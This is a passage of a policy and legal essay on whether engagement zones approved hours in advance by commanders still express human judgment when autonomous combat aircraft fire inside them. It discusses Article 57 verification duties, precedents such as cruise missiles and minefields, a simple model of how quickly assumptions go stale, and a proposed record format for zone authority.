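Almost all the shooters were people, some of them supervising a machine. Of these weapons, Patriot came closest to choosing targets by itself, but its crew still had to decide whether to engage the Tornado. Patriot's two shootdowns are too few to predict how often mission autonomy software would mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy inside a correctly drawn box. Test ranges could supply some of the missing data, because software can log every shot the boundary blocked or allowed. The trials would need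 friendly and neutral aircraft with dead transponders and late route changes, because human crews made mistakes under those conditions.

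## Does a zone drawn hours earlier still express the commander's judgment?

Suppose the commander in the notional example approves the box of airspace at 08:00, six hours before it opens. The enemy bombers may still be on the ground, and the commander can't know which of them will fly into the box or what else will be there. If the CCA shoots one down at 15:00 without anyone approving the shot, the last human decision behind it was made seven hours earlier. Some of the information used in that decision may be older, because planning for a day's flying starts up to three days ahead.

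The commander remains responsible for the attack however long ago they drew the zone, but it is harder to say whether they exercised any judgment over it. A commander's careful decision at 08:00 may be better than a pilot's hurried one at 15:00, but the earlier decision depends on facts that may have changed.

### The case for deciding in advance

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, prefers a careful decision made early. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement for a person to approve every attack. Such approval needs a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare.

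Carey's evidence comes from the front line. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side where drones make movement close to suicidal. Other estimates put it at 15 to 20 kilometres and widening. Jamming inside the belt routinely cuts the link between a drone and its operator. The operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact. When the link holds, operators report that attacks come faster than they can meaningfully review.

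This is good evidence that links fail and operators get overloaded, but weaker evidence for letting a machine choose its targets, because an operator who locks a drone on to a vehicle has already chosen it. Directive 3000.09 would normally class such a drone as semi-autonomous. A link may also be more practical in air combat, where an F-22 flying near a CCA can use a short-range one. Carey accepts that individual approval still works in some conditions, such as when a drone trails a fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam.

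His point about attention applies more readily to air combat. An operator who approves a machine's proposals in seconds is often, in his words, "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". A pilot answering requests from four CCAs while flying a fighter could easily do the same.

Carey wants commanders to concentrate on two decisions that they can make slowly. The first is the choice of program, which sets the classes of target a weapon may attack, the rules for attacking them and how much it may do on its own. Crews of Aegis warships already choose among preset programs instead of approving every interception. But an attack drone may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory in one flight. No single program suits all three, and commanders cannot change the program during the flight if jamming has cut the link to the drone.

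The commander's second decision is how to divide the area into cells and what risk class, autonomy ceiling and expiry time to give each one. Each weapon has a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out each program. In a cell without civilians or friendly forces, a weapon with a suitable rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a higher-rated weapon could do so, and a person would have to control any other weapon directly.

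The weapon carries the map from launch and switches programs as it passes between cells. When a window ends or the weapon crosses a boundary, it drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation. Carey presumably means a boundary with no valid cell beyond it, since otherwise the weapon could not switch programs on the way. He also allows for navigation drift. A weapon should not have a certificate to act alone in a cell if its position is less certain than that cell can tolerate.

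The western half of the notional box might be low risk, so until 15:00 the CCA could attack enemy bombers there without a pilot's approval. In the eastern half, beside an airline route, it might need a pilot's approval for each shot. If it lost its link, it could keep fighting in the west but would have to hold fire in the east.

Every cell would have a recorded author, rating, timestamp and expiry. After a mistaken attack, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly when drawing it, whether the weapon had honestly earned its certificate, and whether the designation suited the operation. This is an advantage over a pilot's tap on a screen, which leaves little to examine. But Carey's questions mostly concern decisions made before the flight. Investigators who asked them would catch a careless commander and could miss that a cell classified carefully and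 correctly at 08:00 had become wrong by 15:00.

### The objections Carey accepts

Carey concedes that the hardest part would be classifying the cells correctly and revising them as the fighting shifts. Commanders would still have to trade civilian risk against military effect, and certification would never be perfect. But he argues that armed forces already know these problems, and that staffs produce the intelligence such maps would need.

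He also expects software to become better than people at classifying cells as conditions change. He would welcome machine-drafted maps if people still made the final decisions, because staff can choose cells large enough for a person to review properly.

Choosing a time limit is hard because shorter limits require more decisions. Suppose staff divide a notional theatre of 600 by 600 nautical miles into 200 equal cells. If every cell expires after two hours, they must make 2,400 decisions a day, or one every 36 seconds. An officer working alone at that pace would be approving the software's map with little scrutiny, much as an overloaded operator approves its targets. A 12-hour expiry would allow 3.6 minutes per cell, but the decisions could be up to 12 hours old when the weapons used them, instead of two.

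Staff could avoid this by delegating authority in only a few cells and leaving the rest closed. Carey's proposal is therefore more convincing for a small number of zones that somebody has time to think about than as a way to govern a whole battlefield.

### Judgment across the whole engagement

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) objects to describing people as in, on or out of the loop, because people design a weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. In Deveraux's view, they therefore control it throughout, even if nobody approves the final strike. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define what appropriate human judgment requires across the whole engagement process, rather than focus on what an operator can do after activation.

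The proposed policy would cover staff certification, launch authority, restrictions on use and accountability for mistakes. If staff trained and certified on the weapon planned a lawful attack, the policy would count that as enough human judgment to launch it. A division or a joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. Staff would also complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

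Deveraux is right that a person can exercise more judgment in planning an attack than in the seconds before it. A planning staff can consult lawyers, compare sources and ask what might go wrong, which a pilot in a fight can't. But the test is whether the staff's planning was good before launch, and a good plan can go out of date. The checklist addresses this most directly by limiting time without contact, but it gives no way to calculate the limit.

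One of the monograph's scenarios shows why the limit matters. Loitering munitions watch a supply route that the enemy must use, and may attack when three or more vehicles appear together. That rule might be sensible in the morning, but if refugees or an aid agency started using the road in the afternoon, their lorries would also fit it. Deveraux notes that such strikes could happen without anyone being aware of them, in which case nobody would learn that the rule had stopped working. The proposed remedies, such as reviewing the results by surveillance afterwards, would come too late for that mission, though they would help with the next.

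### The duties to verify and to cancel

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes two duties that make old decisions a legal problem as well as a practical one. Both are in Article 57:

- Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives and that the protocol does not prohibit attacking them.
- Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

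"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the article does not require certainty. The duty to cancel an attack depends on something becoming apparent, which is hard to apply when a CCA has lost its link. If headquarters learns at 14:30 that the box contains an ally's bombers, the mistake is apparent to the commander, but the aircraft has no information about it. A commander who chose a weapon that could not receive that information would have a weak excuse for failing to stop the attack.

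The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but has not ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind the US Air Force as a treaty rule. That matters less if the duties are also customary law, as Jensen holds for the article's precautions in general and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, holds for verification. Sari also reports that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object they attack is the intended target. As a non-party, the United States can dispute the exact wording of the treaty duties, but it could hardly defend a zone by arguing that nobody needed to verify targets in it. Allies that ratified the protocol, as Britain did in 1998, have less room for argument, and Article 57 would bind a British officer who helped to plan a CCA's zone.

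### Why activation may be too early to finish verifying

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into four elements:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Deciding whether the target is legally a military objective.
4. Confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the other tests, which Sari calls individuation.

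At 08:00 the commander can complete the third element for a whole class of aircraft, because an enemy bomber is a military objective. The commander can also decide how confident the software must be before it treats a contact as such a bomber. The commander cannot complete the fourth element, because there is no particular aircraft to confirm yet. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual target selected, not to its class, so a commander cannot fully discharge it when activating the weapon.

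Existing practice on ordinary target lists supports this reading. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing their lists, because a building that housed an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective after the unit leaves. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal also rejected an attempt to show that attacks were lawful by pointing to the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment.

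The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees with Sari about timing. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because no person takes part after that. The commander must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Sari answers that nobody can classify an aircraft before it has appeared.

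These views lead to different zones. Under the ICRC's view, the commander has to shrink the area, the period and the list of targets until every possible strike is foreseeable. Sari would allow the software to complete the verification after activation, if it could meet the legal standard that applies to people. Sari therefore argues that the zone is not sufficient, but does not rule out delegating authority to fire.

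Some weapons rely on their software more than others. Harpy recognises an enemy radar by the emissions that make it a target, and attacks at once. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that compares its camera images with learned images of targets. A CCA would probably be closer to the second weapon. It would infer an aircraft's type from radar returns and other indirect signs, then have to track the right aircraft for the minute its missile is in flight. The software would therefore have many chances to make a mistake after the commander's part is over.

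On Sari's reading, if a person could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. A CCA with a working link and a minute to spare might therefore have to consult the F-22 pilot even in an open zone. A commander could then delegate the decision as a fallback for a lost link or a very short engagement, but not simply to reduce the pilot's workload.

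Expected civilian harm also depends on the actual target and where it is, since a bomber shot down over the sea endangers fewer people than one shot down over a town. When civilians might be at risk, the commander could have the aircraft refer the decision to a person, assess the risk itself, or hold fire. Holding fire requires the simplest software and would rule out few shots in a box over open water, but over land it might rule out most of them.

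Carey describes distinction and proportionality as "substantially judgments based on the environment", and how far that is true depends on the place. If the only aircraft over a stretch of ocean belong to the two sides' air forces, a commander can judge much from the location alone. Where airliners and allied aircraft are also present, the location is of very little help, and the decision depends on the individual aircraft.

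### Do cruise missiles and minefields answer the objection?

Armed forces have long acted on old decisions, and supporters of delegated authority can reasonably ask why a CCA should be different.

A cruise missile fired at a bridge may fly for hours, but before launch the commander can find the bridge, check the intelligence, decide that it is a military objective and give the missile its coordinates. Traffic on the bridge and the reason for destroying it may change during the flight, but the missile will not switch to another bridge. The example shows that commanders may rely on a decision several hours old, but not that they may leave the choice of the individual target open.

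The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy developed in the 1980s, is a closer match. Crews could fire it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, and on arrival it used radar to search the area the ship might have reached. It could in principle have found a different ship. Deveraux rightly cites it as evidence that the US military was willing to give up some control, but the Navy never fired it at an enemy, so there is no combat record to show whether the crews' judgment would still have been sound when the missile arrived.

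Minefields are the closest precedent, because nobody chooses the individual victim. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at one without human approval. Surface ships did not set it off, which excluded merchant shipping and meant the navy mainly had to keep track of friendly submarines. An air-to-air zone has no such simple filter, since a bomber and an airliner can fly at the same height and speed.

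The mine analogy has some legal force because the amended protocol on mines applies several rules about attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The ICRC uses the analogy to argue that an attack begins when a weapon is activated. Sari objects that a mine waits passively, while a weapon like Harpy searches for targets. That difference matters less to a commander's judgment than it might seem, because in both cases the commander has approved a description of the target and a place.

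The way states have dealt with mines weakens the minefield analogy. Their rules on fencing and self-destruction show that they did not trust the original decision to stay sound, and most states later banned anti-personnel mines altogether. A fence keeps civilians out, so whoever steps on a mine is probably a soldier, as the commander assumed. The equivalent for a CCA would be to close the box to other traffic and have somebody watch for intruders. A commander who did both could fairly cite the minefield as a precedent, but one who published the box and turned to other work would be relying on the example of an unfenced and unwatched minefield, which the rules were written to prevent.

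### How quickly a judgment goes stale

If the commander approves the box on the assumption that no unforeseen friendly or civil aircraft will enter it, the risk that this assumption fails grows with time. Suppose, notionally, that such aircraft enter at random but at a steady average rate. The chance that at least one has entered is then:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × hours)

| Unforeseen entries per hour | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours | Time until the chance reaches 10% |
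|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 6 minutes |
| 0.1 | 18% | 45% | 70% | 63 minutes |
| 0.01 | 2% | 6% | 11% | 10.5 hours |

The rate matters as much as the time elapsed. A decision about the quietest airspace in the table has an 11% chance of having failed after 12 hours, while a decision at the middle rate has an 18% chance after two. A rule that every zone expires after two hours would therefore be too strict for the quietest airspace and too lax at the middle rate.

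The chance that the commander's assumption has failed grows with the time since somebody last checked the airspace, not the time since the zone opened. At 0.1 entries an hour, an assumption made at 08:00 has a 45% chance of having failed when the box opens at 14:00 and a 55% chance when it closes at 16:00. Cutting the window to one hour would reduce the second figure only to 50%, while a fresh check at 14:00 would reduce it to 18% without shortening the window. For a zone drawn long in advance, checking the airspace again just before it opens reduces the risk much more than closing it early.

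These percentages are not the chance of shooting down the wrong aircraft. An airliner crosses the width of the box in under four minutes, so at 0.1 entries an hour the chance that one is inside at any given moment is about 0.6%. The software would also have to misidentify it before the aircraft fired on it. A friendly patrol that stays for two hours is a bigger concern, because at the same rate of entry the chance that one is inside is 18%.

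Some assumptions, once they become false, stay false. If the commander assumed that only the enemy flies a certain model of bomber in the region, and an ally sends the same model at 09:00, the assumption is wrong for the rest of the day. The full percentage then applies because the error affects every later hour. A commander should worry more about assumptions like this than about a stray airliner, although both could lead to a wrong shot.

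The steady rate is a simplification. If an airport closes, a dozen airliners may divert through the same airspace within minutes. Entries are probably also more frequent on the first day of a war, when some crews have not yet received the newly published orders. An average taken over a quiet month would make a zone look safer than it is on days like these.

A recent judgment can also be wrong. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide on the Tornado and got it wrong. In northern Iraq, the AWACS crew had current information that never reached the F-15 pilots. Similarly, when a CCA loses its link, headquarters may know what has changed while the aircraft still follows the old zone.

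### What the commander would have to record

The record for a cell needs to give the reasons behind its risk class, in a form that somebody can check, so that others can tell whether the commander's judgment still holds. If the record shows only "low risk", an officer who learns at 13:00 that an airline route is reopening can't tell whether the commander had counted on its being closed. The officer could check a reason such as "the airline route east of the box stays closed until 18:00" more easily than "no significant civil traffic".

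The duty to cancel also requires the commander to name, for each assumption, the event that would end the authority to fire, because an aircraft without a link can act only on events that somebody listed beforehand. A person must also watch for the events that the aircraft can't detect. The table shows what such a record might contain for the notional box.

| Part of the record | Notional entry |
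|---|---|
| Judgment | Enemy bombers of one named model are lawful targets inside the box, if two independent sources identify them |
| Assumptions | No ally flies this model in the region; the airline route stays closed until 18:00; no friendly aircraft enter except the F-22 and its CCAs |
| Last check | 13:45, against the current radar picture and the allies' flight schedules |
| Cancelling events the aircraft can detect | A civil transponder signal inside the box; loss of satellite navigation; disagreement between the two sources |
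| Cancelling events only headquarters can detect | An ally deploys the same model; the airline route reopens; the radar covering the eastern edge fails |
| Reviewer | A named officer on duty throughout, with the radar picture and the power to withdraw the authority |
| Expiry | 14:45, unless the reviewer checks the assumptions again |

If there are 0.1 unforeseen entries an hour and the commander accepts a 10% chance that the assumption has failed, the authority can last about an hour after the last check. The box could still stay open until 16:00, but the reviewer would have to confirm it twice before then. Each confirmation would reach the aircraft as a renewal of its authority.

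The record also answers part of the legal objection. It separates what the commander has decided (the class of target and the conditions) from what the software must still do, which is confirm that a particular aircraft belongs to that class. Although the record does not make the software any better at telling one bomber from another, lawyers could use it to ask whether testing supports the software's part, instead of arguing in general terms about whether a zone contains judgment.

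Someone other than the officer who drew the zone should review it, because that officer may be slow to see that its assumptions have failed. The reviewer also needs information that the aircraft lacks, or the review will add little to what the software already does. One officer could probably watch three or four zones with care, but with 50 would end up approving them without checking. If nobody is free to review a zone, the commander should leave it closed or require a pilot to approve each shot.

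Commanders would also need a realistic estimate of how quickly conditions in a zone change, and at first they would have to guess. Deveraux suggests a shared database of mishaps with autonomous weapons, modelled on the aviation safety database. It would be more useful if it also recorded every failed assumption, even when no shot was fired. If staff recorded 40 unforeseen entries into zones over 400 hours of operation, the rate would be 0.1 an hour, and they could use it instead of habit to set the next zone's time limit.
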